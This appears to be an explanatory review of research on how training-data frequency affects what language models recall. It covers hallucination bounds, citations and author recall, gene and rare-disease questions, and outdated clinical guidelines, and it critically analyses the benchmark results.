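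The harm therefore came from the many other rare facts rather than the amount of text. The web is full of such facts, from product serial numbers to details of private lives, so a model may learn much less from 100 mentions of an enzyme in a web-scale corpus than in a clean experiment. Putting a special marker at the start of every useful text partly solved the problem, cutting the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of two. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar effect by starting each document with the name of its website.

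Varied wording in the training documents also improves accuracy. In earlier work, the same researchers found that models trained on one fixed version of each biography could recite it but answer almost no questions about it. Training on varied versions solved this problem, and the newer experiments showed that these versions take up little or no extra capacity, even when a language model rewrites each biography 40 times. A chatbot is therefore likely to answer questions about a finding more accurately if it was trained on ten papers that each describe the finding in their own words than if it was trained on ten copies of one abstract.

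### Facts that appear only once

The rarest facts appear in the training documents once or never. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower limit on the errors that such facts cause. Their proof extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) to cases where a model is asked a question and can answer "I don't know".

The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how likely the next statement in a sample is to be about somebody new. The estimate is the share of statements so far whose subject has appeared only once. If ten statements about birthdays include four about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about three other people, the estimate is 3/10. When many people appear just once, the sample has probably missed many others.

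Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, or sr. It is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the total number of training examples. Let E be the number of possible wrong answers to each question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and the total probability of those same answers in the training text. Training a model to predict the next token tends to keep δ small.

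The proof mainly assumes that the facts are arbitrary. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, so a model can't infer it from the rest of the corpus. The proof also assumes that the training data contains no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when these last three assumptions fail.

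A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers. Take a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0) with 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%:

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000 ≈ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

The model must get at least about 18% of the questions wrong. With only 10,000 training examples, the third term grows to 0.90 and this lower limit falls below zero, which is consistent with any error rate.

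The unavoidable errors are on questions that the training data never answered, and the singletons only help to estimate how many such questions there are. A perfect memorizer would remember every fact after one exposure, so the result does not prove that models get the facts wrong that they saw only once. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate to about sr. Real models also fail on many facts that were in their training data, so their error rates can be much higher than the limit.

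A model can also avoid these errors by giving up calibration, for example by declining to answer whenever it is unsure. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested both parts of the theory in simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations.

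Many scientific facts are less arbitrary than birthdays. Statements such as 2.345754 < 8.754 are at the other extreme, because a model can work them out without having seen them. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that discoveries often lie between these extremes, because existing data makes some candidates plausible without establishing whether they are true.

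Researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce given patterns of gene regulation. The test answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models found more of these answers when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. So although such rare facts are associated with hallucination, they can also help a model guess new findings.

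Uzunoglu and colleagues calculate how many false statements such guesses produce. If each plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, a model makes an average of one false statement for every discovery, and if the chance is 10%, it makes nine. A chatbot may therefore sometimes state a new finding correctly without having read about it, but a user couldn't easily tell that answer from the false ones.

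### Whether newer models depend less on repetition

Kandpal and colleagues tested models from 2022 and earlier. Later researchers have done similar counts of training documents for newer open models, and have measured rarity in another way for commercial chatbots.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained twelve small models on English Wikipedia after labeling its mentions of people, places and things, including indirect ones such as "the team". The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the subject's page views did. Increasing the model's size from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but made little difference to rarer ones. But as training went on, the largest model learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer, and forgot some that had appeared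 more than a thousand times.

Models with more than a billion parameters seem to need less repetition. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined how consistently a model encodes relations such as the one between countries and their currencies. A 7-billion-parameter version of the open model OLMo reached a consistent encoding after far fewer mentions of the two items together than a 1-billion-parameter version, but the comparison covered only three models.

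In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) correlated accuracy with how often the training corpus mentions the subject of a question. The correlation fell with model size in OLMo 2, from 0.21 at 1 billion parameters to 0.15 at 32 billion, but rose in the older Pythia models, from 0.18 at 410 million to 0.22 at 12 billion. The correlations are low partly because they were calculated from individual questions rather than averages, and partly because mentions of the subject were counted whether or not the answer appeared too. OLMo 2's corpus is about ten times as large as Pythia's, which may explain the different trends. The smaller OLMo 2 models may have already learned most of the common facts, so that the larger ones added rarer facts, while the larger Pythia models may still have been adding mainly common ones.

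Accuracy also depends on which name the question uses. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, swapping names in this way changed whether the answer was correct in 23.7% of cases. Genes and chemical compounds often have several names, so a chatbot that answers a question about one of them correctly might get it wrong when a user chooses a less common name.

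Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested the models behind leading chatbots on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about it without that text. The questions covered each fact in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

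GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Yet they failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when answering directly, and 11 to 12% when they could reason first. Calderon and colleagues used page views to measure how well known each fact was. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Gap in points |
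|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

Rarity therefore still matters, but in these models it mostly affects recall rather than storage. Model size has a large effect on storage. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model failed to store fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Recall improved less, and a growing share of the remaining errors involved facts that the model had stored.

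For facts like these, a model evidently needs far fewer than 10¹⁸ parameters. But even a little-viewed Wikipedia page is a prominent source that developers tend to include in their corpora. A result that appears in one specialist paper may be much rarer than anything in this test, so the small gap in storage probably does not extend to it. The test can also overstate how much a model has stored, because the text before a fact, about 100 words on average, can help the model guess.

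*Thinking to Recall* (2026) investigates two explanations for why reasoning helps with questions that require no working out. The extra tokens may give the model more computation before it answers, even if they are only filler, and writing down related facts may make the right one easier to retrieve. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of facts that they had not stored.

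Telling a model to think improves its recall only slightly if it already reasons by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that this instruction raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. Because models learn to reason mostly on tasks such as mathematics and coding, the paper proposes training them to reason in ways that help them recall what they know.

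It is harder to tell whether rephrased training text has weakened the effect of rarity in commercial chatbots, because developers do not publish how often such text restates rare facts. The controlled experiments suggest that rephrasing should help, and Anthropic's corpus, for example, includes text generated by other models. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question no longer made a significant difference to the models they tested, which is consistent with training on varied text, but reversing a question still did. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed that order.

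Most of this evidence concerns people, places and works of art, because software can recognize their names. In medicine, Badhe and colleagues cite a study in which open models failed to predict about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant symptoms. Counting the documents that report a finding such as "this compound blocks that enzyme only at low temperatures" is harder, because a document can mention both the compound and the enzyme without reporting the finding. For scientific topics, researchers therefore usually rely on proxies, such as a paper's citations or the number of papers about a gene.

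## Little-cited papers and little-studied genes

A paper's citation count can serve as a proxy for how many training documents mention it, because papers that cite it normally give at least its title and first author.

### References that GPT-4.1 chose itself

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. The model, which OpenAI has since replaced, had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and could not search. Niimi looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026), covers the same references in more detail.

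For the real papers, Niimi used software to compare each generated reference with the true one, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Similarity rose by about 0.2 for every tenfold increase in citations, and its correlation with the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. For papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced many references almost word for word, including one with 12 authors.

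Niimi overstates GPT-4.1's reliability by describing this level as a threshold beyond which the model has memorized references nearly verbatim. The follow-up puts the threshold at 1,248 citations, but this is just the lowest count among the near-perfect references, and other references above it contained errors. Niimi gave each reference 2 points if it was completely correct, 1 if it was partly correct and 0 if the paper did not exist. The half with more than about 818 citations averaged 1.245 points, so if GPT-4.1 invented none of those 49 papers, only about 12 of the references were completely correct. The similarity score is also lenient, since a reference with false co-authors, journal, volume and pages still got 0.80.

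The less-cited half averaged 0.725 points, but part of its difference from the more-cited half arises because it includes 17 invented papers, which have no citations. Without them, it would average about 1.09 points.

The accuracy of some details in a reference is much more closely related to the paper's citation count than the accuracy of others. Niimi checked seven details in the 68 partly correct references. The title and first author were steadily more accurate for papers with more citations (correlations of 0.60 and 0.50). Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong below about 1,000 citations and improved only above that. The accuracy of volume and page numbers was weakly correlated with citations, and the accuracy of the publication year had almost no correlation with them (0.04). This is probably because people who discuss a paper online often mention its title and first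 author, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

The result for the year may come partly from the test itself, because the prompt asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. Niimi prints four faulty references next to the true ones, and GPT-4.1 dated all four to 2023, although the papers came out between 2020 and 2022. The analysis also left out the 15 completely correct references, all of which had the right year. Niimi suggests another explanation, that GPT-4.1 guesses a year when the topic was popular.

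GPT-4.1 also made mistakes about very famous papers by blending similar ones. It attributed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote two heavily cited papers called "Generative adversarial nets" and "Generative adversarial networks" but no such review. So more text about a subject does not always help if much of it is about something with nearly the same name.

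### A random sample of papers

Because GPT-4.1 picked the papers, Niimi's sample consists largely of famous ones. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, instead drew papers at random from a database. They started with 1.92 million papers published up to 2019, with a median of 7 citations. From these they selected 9,108 papers in eight sciences, with up to 100 from each science at each of 13 citation levels. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of each paper and asked who wrote it. All three models have since been replaced, and none could search.

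To score partly correct answers, the team counted the authors that the model named correctly (M), the names it gave that were wrong (H) and the true authors it left out (U):

error = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

If a paper has five authors and a model gives five names, three of them correct, then M is 3, H is 2 and U is 2, so the error is 4/7, or 0.57. A perfect answer scores 0, and an answer with no correct names scores 1.

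For papers with at most two citations, the average error was above 0.98 for all three models. For papers with more than 4,096 citations, it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows GPT-4o's error at six of the citation levels, along with the average number of times a paper's title and first author appear together in the training corpus of the open model OLMo 2.

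| Citations | Share of the 1.92 million papers | Average matches in OLMo 2's corpus | GPT-4o's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 33–64 | 10.7% | 2 | 0.96 |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 11 | 0.93 |
| 513–1,024 | 0.3% | 34 | 0.82 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 148 | 0.73 |
| More than 4,096 | 0.01% | 661 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o's error barely falls until a paper has several hundred citations, which very few papers get. GPT-4o also shows no sign of near-verbatim recall just above 1,000 citations. GPT-4.1 may have had more knowledge than GPT-4o, but the choice of papers probably matters more. A model that recommends papers can limit itself to those it has memorized, while a random sample includes many it has not.

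### Whether citations measure coverage

The matches in OLMo 2's corpus suggest that highly cited papers appear more often in training text, but the relationship is loose for individual papers. Except at the highest citation level, at least half of the papers had no matches, so a few papers with many matches produced the high averages. The search also missed many mentions because it was sensitive to formatting. When Zhong and colleagues capitalized every word of the titles, the average number of matches for the most-cited papers fell from 661 to 18. They also tried counting Google results, but short titles matched unrelated pages. For example, "Is this tragic or comic", a paper with no citations, got 49 million results.

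Citations also depend on age and field. Older papers have had longer to collect them, and biology papers in the database averaged 45 citations, compared with 25 in mathematics. Zhong and colleagues therefore adjusted statistically for year, field, number of authors and title length. Each doubling of citations was still associated with a 34 to 36% reduction in the odds of an error. This is one of the few results that separate the effect of coverage from that of newness, because every paper was years old when developers trained these models, and among papers of similar age the models did much better on those with more citations.

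GPT-4o's average error was somewhat higher in materials science (0.97) than in physics (0.85). Zhong and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that more materials science papers are behind paywalls or in files that are hard to convert to text, in which case the same number of citations would represent less training text.

### Recognizing authors without recalling them

Models may have stored more about little-cited papers than these errors suggest. In a second test, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o four author lists for each paper, three of them made up of random authors from the same field, and asked it to pick the right one. For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o scored 79% after correction for guessing, although it could name almost none of their authors unaided. The team concludes that the errors are mainly failures to retrieve stored information. Calderon and colleagues found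 much the same for facts from Wikipedia.

But GPT-4o could pass this test without having stored anything about the paper. If its training data linked one of the listed people to heart valves, it could match that person to a title about heart valves. The team made the test harder by keeping the true first author in every list and replacing one other author with somebody who had worked with that person. The corrected score fell to 53%.

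Even in this version, a model may be able to find the true author list by comparing the options, without recognizing the paper. If each wrong list changes a different author, the true list is the one that most resembles the other three. Chandak and colleagues showed that a model can exploit such clues on other multiple-choice tests. So GPT-4o probably recognizes some obscure papers, but the share may be lower than 53%.

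The first test may also exaggerate how often a chatbot would invent authors in ordinary conversation, because the prompt required names and did not allow the model to say it didn't know. For papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

Models seem to have some internal information about how well known a paper is. Zhong and colleagues examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.2, just before they began to answer. This activity predicted about 60% of the variation in the logarithm of the paper's citation count, compared with 13% for the words of the title. A developer could perhaps use this signal to warn users or trigger a search.

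### Little-studied genes

Questions about a gene's location or type test scientific knowledge more directly than questions about who wrote a paper. In *SciHorizon-Gene*, Huang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built more than 540,000 questions from databases covering over 190,000 human genes and tested 27 models on a sample of 2,710.

Huang and colleagues divided the genes by their symbols. The American database NCBI Gene gives any gene without an established symbol a provisional one, made up of the letters LOC and a number. Genes with LOC symbols have very few associated papers, so the team treated them as the low-attention group and all other genes as the high-attention group. The models had to choose each gene's full name, chromosome and type, such as whether it codes for a protein. The team repeated each question with the correct answer in every position so that a preference for, say, the first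 option would not affect the scores.

The table gives accuracy for low-attention genes, followed by accuracy for high-attention genes. All five models have since had successors.

| Model | Full name | Chromosome | Gene type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33%, 96% | 15%, 24% | 62%, 65% |
| GPT-4o | 32%, 100% | 36%, 42% | 54%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 99% | 31%, 63% | 47%, 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27%, 98% | 26%, 65% | 60%, 87% |
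| GPT-5 | 36%, 99% | 36%, 69% | 54%, 94% |

The gap is widest for full names, but this is the weakest evidence that coverage matters, because established symbols are often abbreviations. Someone who has never heard of TP53 could still match it to "tumor protein p53" if the other options do not fit the letters. A symbol such as LOC followed by nine digits gives no such clue. Models may therefore do well on high-attention genes partly by matching letters, as the 96% score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model, suggests.

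A model could identify gene type more accurately for well-studied genes without knowing anything about individual genes. Most research is on genes that code for proteins, while many LOC genes do not code for any, so a model that assumed every gene codes for a protein would be right more often on the well-studied group.

The chromosome question is the best test of the three, because a gene's symbol seldom reveals the gene's location. GPT-5 was 33 points more accurate on high-attention genes than on low-attention ones, and the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 38 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, accuracy rose by 27 points on high-attention genes but by less than one point on low-attention genes.

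Even here, the two groups differ in more than the number of papers. A provisional symbol often means that biologists are unsure what the gene does or whether it works at all, and its records may be less settled. Huang and colleagues also compared only two groups, without testing whether accuracy rises steadily with the number of papers among genes with established symbols. A steady rise would be stronger evidence.

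Extra training on biomedical text did not reliably help. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged 41% across all the gene tasks, against 48% for the general model. BioMistral 7B, which is Mistral 7B trained further on biomedical papers, and the original Mistral 7B both averaged about 34%. Huang and colleagues suggest that biomedical papers and clinical notes contain few of the specific details tested, such as a gene's location. This fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that documents help a model answer a question mainly if they mention both the question's subject and its answer.

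For some genes, the databases record no location, so the correct choice was "no right answer". GPT-4o chose it 91% of the time, GPT-5 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 24%. A model that is more accurate on well-studied genes may therefore be more likely to make up an answer when none exists.

### Rare diseases

Rare diseases seem a good further test, since doctors see few cases and write less about most of them. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of patients' symptoms and other findings, and checked whether the first diagnosis each model proposed was correct. They compared accuracy on diseases that affect at least one person in 100,000 with accuracy on rarer ones, which they call ultra-rare.

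Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was right in 39% of the cases of more common diseases and 5% of the ultra-rare ones. With reasoning switched on, the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, was right in 50% and 22%. The ultra-rare cases do not seem to be much harder in themselves, because a simple program that compares a patient's findings with a database of disease profiles fell only from 31% to 26%. However, some of the profiles may draw on the same publications as the patient records, which would inflate the program's scores.

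A few well-known diseases exaggerate the drop in accuracy. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 35% of the cases in the more common group. When Jiang and colleagues gave every disease equal weight, the small models' accuracy on that group fell from about 40% to about 10%. With this weighting, the small models were about two to six times as accurate on the more common diseases as on the ultra-rare ones, compared with 9 to 25 times in the original figures.

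It is also unclear how much of the remaining drop comes from a lack of text. A disease can be extremely rare and still have a large literature, for example because it revealed how an important gene works. Jiang and colleagues cite RareArena, another benchmark from 2026, on which accuracy rose with the number of times a disease was mentioned in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and did not fall with rarity among patients. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with similar numbers of published cases in their own collection, however, about 95% of the gap between more common and ultra-rare diseases remained. But the number of cases is a rough measure of coverage, and when they matched diseases individually they had only 13 pairs. The rare-disease results are therefore weaker evidence about coverage than the results on authors and chromosomes.

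### Knowing who wrote a paper and what it found

A chatbot may be able to report what a paper found even if it cannot name who wrote it. Author lists are arbitrary, so a model cannot infer them from other knowledge. It can sometimes infer a finding from related research, and it may also have learned the finding from reviews and textbooks that name only the first author or nobody. An error of 0.99 in naming who wrote little-cited papers therefore does not mean that a chatbot would get 99% of questions about the papers' results wrong.

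Conversely, a thousand papers may cite a study for its method without mentioning a particular measurement it reports. A model trained on those papers could give the study's title and first author correctly, even if its training data included the measurement only in the original paper, or not at all. Questions usually concern one statement in a paper, and a citation count doesn't show how often other papers repeat that statement.

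The most direct test would be to ask models about the findings of randomly chosen papers at each citation level, but none of these studies did so. Such a test would also have to check whether each finding still holds. A paper keeps its citations after later research contradicts it, so a model's training data may contain the outdated result in far more documents than the correction.

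## Clinical guidelines that changed

Medicine has an unusually clear record of accepted knowledge that later research replaced. Professional societies issue clinical guidelines, which are official advice on diagnosing and treating a condition, and revise them every few years as evidence accumulates. When a revision changes a recommendation, the same question has an old answer and a new one, and experts endorsed each when it was issued. Researchers can therefore check whether a chatbot that misses the current answer gives the old one instead.

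In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (May 2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues introduced TempoMed-Bench, a benchmark built from clinical recommendations that changed. They started with 23,195 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, that had "guideline" in the title or article type. A language model picked out the guidelines that professional societies had issued and looked for earlier versions from the same society on the same topic, which gave 3,411 series. Where the full texts were available, a model compared the latest version with each earlier one and extracted recommendations that had changed. A second model checked that the old and new recommendations concerned the same patients and the same decision, which left 721 pairs.

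For each pair, a model wrote a question in the style of an American medical exam. The question describes a patient or a clinical situation and names the society and year of its guideline. One option matches the current guideline, one matches the outdated version, two are plausible but match neither, and the fifth is "I don't know".

In one question, a 45-year-old Korean woman asks whether she is obese. She is 160 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, which gives a body mass index of 24.2. Her waist measures 87 cm, and she has diabetes and a fatty liver. The model must choose the right approach under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2024 guideline.

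In 2022 the society defined adult obesity as a BMI of 25 or more. Her BMI is lower, so the outdated option is that she is not obese. In 2024 the society began to require evidence of excess body fat, such as a waist measurement, in addition to BMI. The current option is to use her waist measurement to confirm excess fat and to diagnose "clinical obesity" because she has diabetes and fatty liver. One wrong option is to rely on her waist measurement alone, and the other is to order a body scan but put off any diagnosis until her BMI reaches 25.

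Even this answer key is debatable, because "in addition to BMI" could mean that her BMI must still reach 25. Guan and colleagues built the benchmark mostly with language models and do not report having doctors check the questions, so other answer keys may be doubtful too.

### Current and outdated answers

The models answered without searching. The table gives the percentage of each kind of response for five of the 14 models. The last column is recalculated using only the responses that picked one of the four medical options.

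| Model | Current | Outdated | Wrong | "I don't know" | Invalid | Current, among medical options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 9.1 | 82.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 | 24.4 | 0.1 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 58.3 |

When GPT-5 picked an incorrect medical option, it picked the outdated one 84% of the time, although there were two other wrong options. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, more often chose options that matched neither the old guideline nor the new one. GPT-4o has the lowest score in the table only because it often declined to answer. When it did choose a medical option, it was right slightly more often than GPT-5.

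The last column also helps explain a discrepancy in the paper. In the results of a later experiment with search tools, GPT-5's accuracy without search is 79.7%, not 70.7%. Guan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but leaving out the invalid and "I don't know" responses gives almost exactly the higher figure:

70.69 / (70.69 + 15.05 + 2.87) = 79.8%

The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives 78.1%, which matches its baseline in the search experiment, so the two sets of figures probably come from the same answers with different denominators. Comparing GPT-5's 70.7% without search to its best result with search, 85.3%, would suggest that search adds almost 15 points, but the like-for-like gain is under 6.

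### Asking about an older version

Guan and colleagues then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline. With "2022" in place of "2024", the right answer for the Korean patient is that she is not obese. The models' accuracy on these historical questions was 25 to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. GPT-5 got 37.7% of the historical questions right and GPT-4.1 got 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among the four medical options.

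Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older knowledge during training. Another possibility is that a model has learned the old advice but not when it applied. It could have learned, for example, that Korean doctors diagnosed obesity by BMI alone, but not that they still did so in 2022. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, generated conversations in which a simulated clinician follows a recommendation from one of 3,418 guidelines. GPT-5 identified the recommendation in 79.5% of the conversations but gave the guideline's correct title in only 29.7%. Niimi likewise found that GPT-4.1 was no better at dating heavily cited papers than less-cited ones.

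The design of the questions probably widens the gap. Guan and colleagues told the model that wrote the questions to make the current recommendation option A and the outdated one option B. They later varied the order and labels, but two of their three methods leave the current answer either labeled A or in first place. A model that tends to pick the first option would score higher on the current questions and lower on the historical ones.

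The details of a question can also give away the current answer. In one example, a radiotherapy department wants electronic safety checklists that fill in treatment settings automatically and warn staff about values outside the permitted range. The answer based on the current guideline offers both features and a formal risk analysis, while the answer based on the older guideline is a "basic electronic checklist". Someone who had read neither guideline would probably choose the current answer, which would be wrong if the question gave the older year.

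In another test, Guan and colleagues asked models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one under the latest guideline at the time. Ideally, a model would accept the old recommendation until the revision and the new one from then on. Judging by the published percentages, the test covered 55 changes. GPT-5 followed the ideal pattern for two of them, GPT-4.1 for one, and three smaller models for none.

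This test is strict, because each change requires 54 answers and a few slips may spoil the ideal pattern. To match that pattern, a model must also accept the old recommendation for years before the society had issued any guideline on the subject, so a model that sensibly answered "no" for those years would fail. The results show that models do not reliably connect medical advice with dates, but the results probably make the models look more erratic than they are.

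### Reviews that reached a new conclusion

Eight months earlier, *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) had used systematic reviews to study outdated medical knowledge. In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a question, judge their quality and combine the results. Cochrane, an international organization known for such reviews, updates many of them when new evidence appears.

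Vladika and colleagues built a dataset called MedRevQA from 16,501 Cochrane abstracts published between 2000 and January 2024. They used GPT-4o mini to turn each review's objective into a question and label its conclusion "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". A physician and a researcher with a background in biomedical engineering checked 100 examples and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the labels correct.

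Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once and had changed its conclusion on 512 of them. These 512 form a second dataset, MedChangeQA, whose labels the two annotators checked by hand. On one of these questions, whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children, reviewers called for better studies in 2011. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, although the benefit may be small.

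Some conclusions became less certain. In 2014 Cochrane reviewers found that probiotics prevent severe necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in premature babies. In 2023 they rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials. When Vladika and colleagues asked Mistral 24B, an open model from January 2025, it answered that probiotics can reduce the risk and cited the 2014 review.

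Across all 512 questions, the evidence that models rely on outdated conclusions is weaker than this example suggests. Vladika and colleagues compared each model's answers with the outdated labels and then with the latest ones. They scored each comparison using F1, averaged over the three labels. The F1 score for a label combines how often the model is right when it gives that label with the share of that label's cases it finds.

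| Model | All of MedRevQA | MedChangeQA, outdated labels | MedChangeQA, latest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.9 | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.8 | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 45.7 | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 37.9 | 29.3 | 33.2 |

Six of the eight models tested matched the outdated labels better than the latest ones, but mostly by three points or less. Random guessing among the three labels would be right about 33% of the time, and on the changed questions most models did little better than that against either set of labels. They gave the outdated label 32 to 41% of the time.

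Caution can also look like outdated knowledge in this test, because the most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite conclusion. A model that always answered "not enough information" would match 46% of the outdated labels and only 31% of the latest ones, without having memorized any review. TempoMed-Bench avoids this problem by using a specific recommendation as its outdated option and offering "I don't know" as a separate choice. Its finding that GPT-5 gave outdated advice 15% of the time is therefore more convincing.

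### A gradual decline across the cutoff

Both research groups found that models are less accurate on more recent medical knowledge. On TempoMed-Bench, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the publication year of the current guideline, with no sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. On MedRevQA, average scores across five models were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. According to Vladika and colleagues, all five had cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoffs cannot explain a decline that began six years earlier.

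The decline is more certain than the absence of a sharp drop. The current guidelines in TempoMed-Bench date from 2008 to 2026, with an average of only 38 questions per year, so chance alone could move a year's score by about 15 points in either direction. Accuracy can also fall only so far. A model that had never encountered a change could still score about 50% by ruling out the two wrong options and guessing between the old and new advice.

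A model's answers may also match guidelines published after its release. Tan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, followed some later recommendations, and read 20 such cases to find out why. Some recommendations repeated old advice, such as the American vaccination guidance from August 2024 that again recommended a yearly flu shot for everyone aged six months or older. Others were already in the medical literature, or called only for tact and empathy. Lenient grading also contributed. When a British guideline recommended the drug tebentafusp for a rare eye cancer, the model grading the answers gave GPT-4o credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general.

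TempoMed-Bench leaves out advice that stayed the same, but changed advice often has a long history too. In 2021 Spanish cancer specialists did not formally recommend "watch and wait", which means monitoring patients instead of operating when a rectal tumor seems to have disappeared after initial treatment. They reserved it for clinical trials and selected patients. In 2025 they advised doctors to present it as an option to all such patients, because its results are comparable to surgery's. A model trained in 2024 could have learned much of the supporting evidence and predicted the change.

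Research outside medicine has also found a gradual effect. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that a model's performance on a text worsens smoothly as the gap in time between the text and the model's training data grows. The decline is greater when the text is newer than the training data than when it is older.

### Whether repetition explains the decline

Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training text than older ones, which other papers have cited for years. This would be the same effect of document counts that Kandpal and colleagues measured with trivia questions.

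Vladika and colleagues found some evidence for it in the open corpus behind OLMo 2. They searched the corpus for the title of every review in MedRevQA and found that the typical number of matches fell almost steadily with the year of publication. Accuracy is also lower on newer reviews, but Vladika and colleagues did not test whether OLMo 2 was more accurate on reviews with more matches. Newer reviews might instead be harder, for example because they address narrower questions. A title search also cannot distinguish between two versions of a review that share a title, even if they reach different conclusions.

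Repetition does not obviously explain why models give current advice more often than outdated advice on the same topic. The outdated guideline has had more time to be cited, yet GPT-5 chose the current answer almost five times as often. One reason may be that many of the "current" guidelines are old. If a society last revised its advice in 2012, the newer version has had well over a decade to spread and may now be repeated more often than the version it replaced. The clues in the questions probably also contribute.

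If repetition is the cause, models should give outdated answers most often just after a revision and less often as the new advice spreads. Guan and colleagues could check this by grouping the answers they already have according to the number of years between the revision and the model's cutoff.

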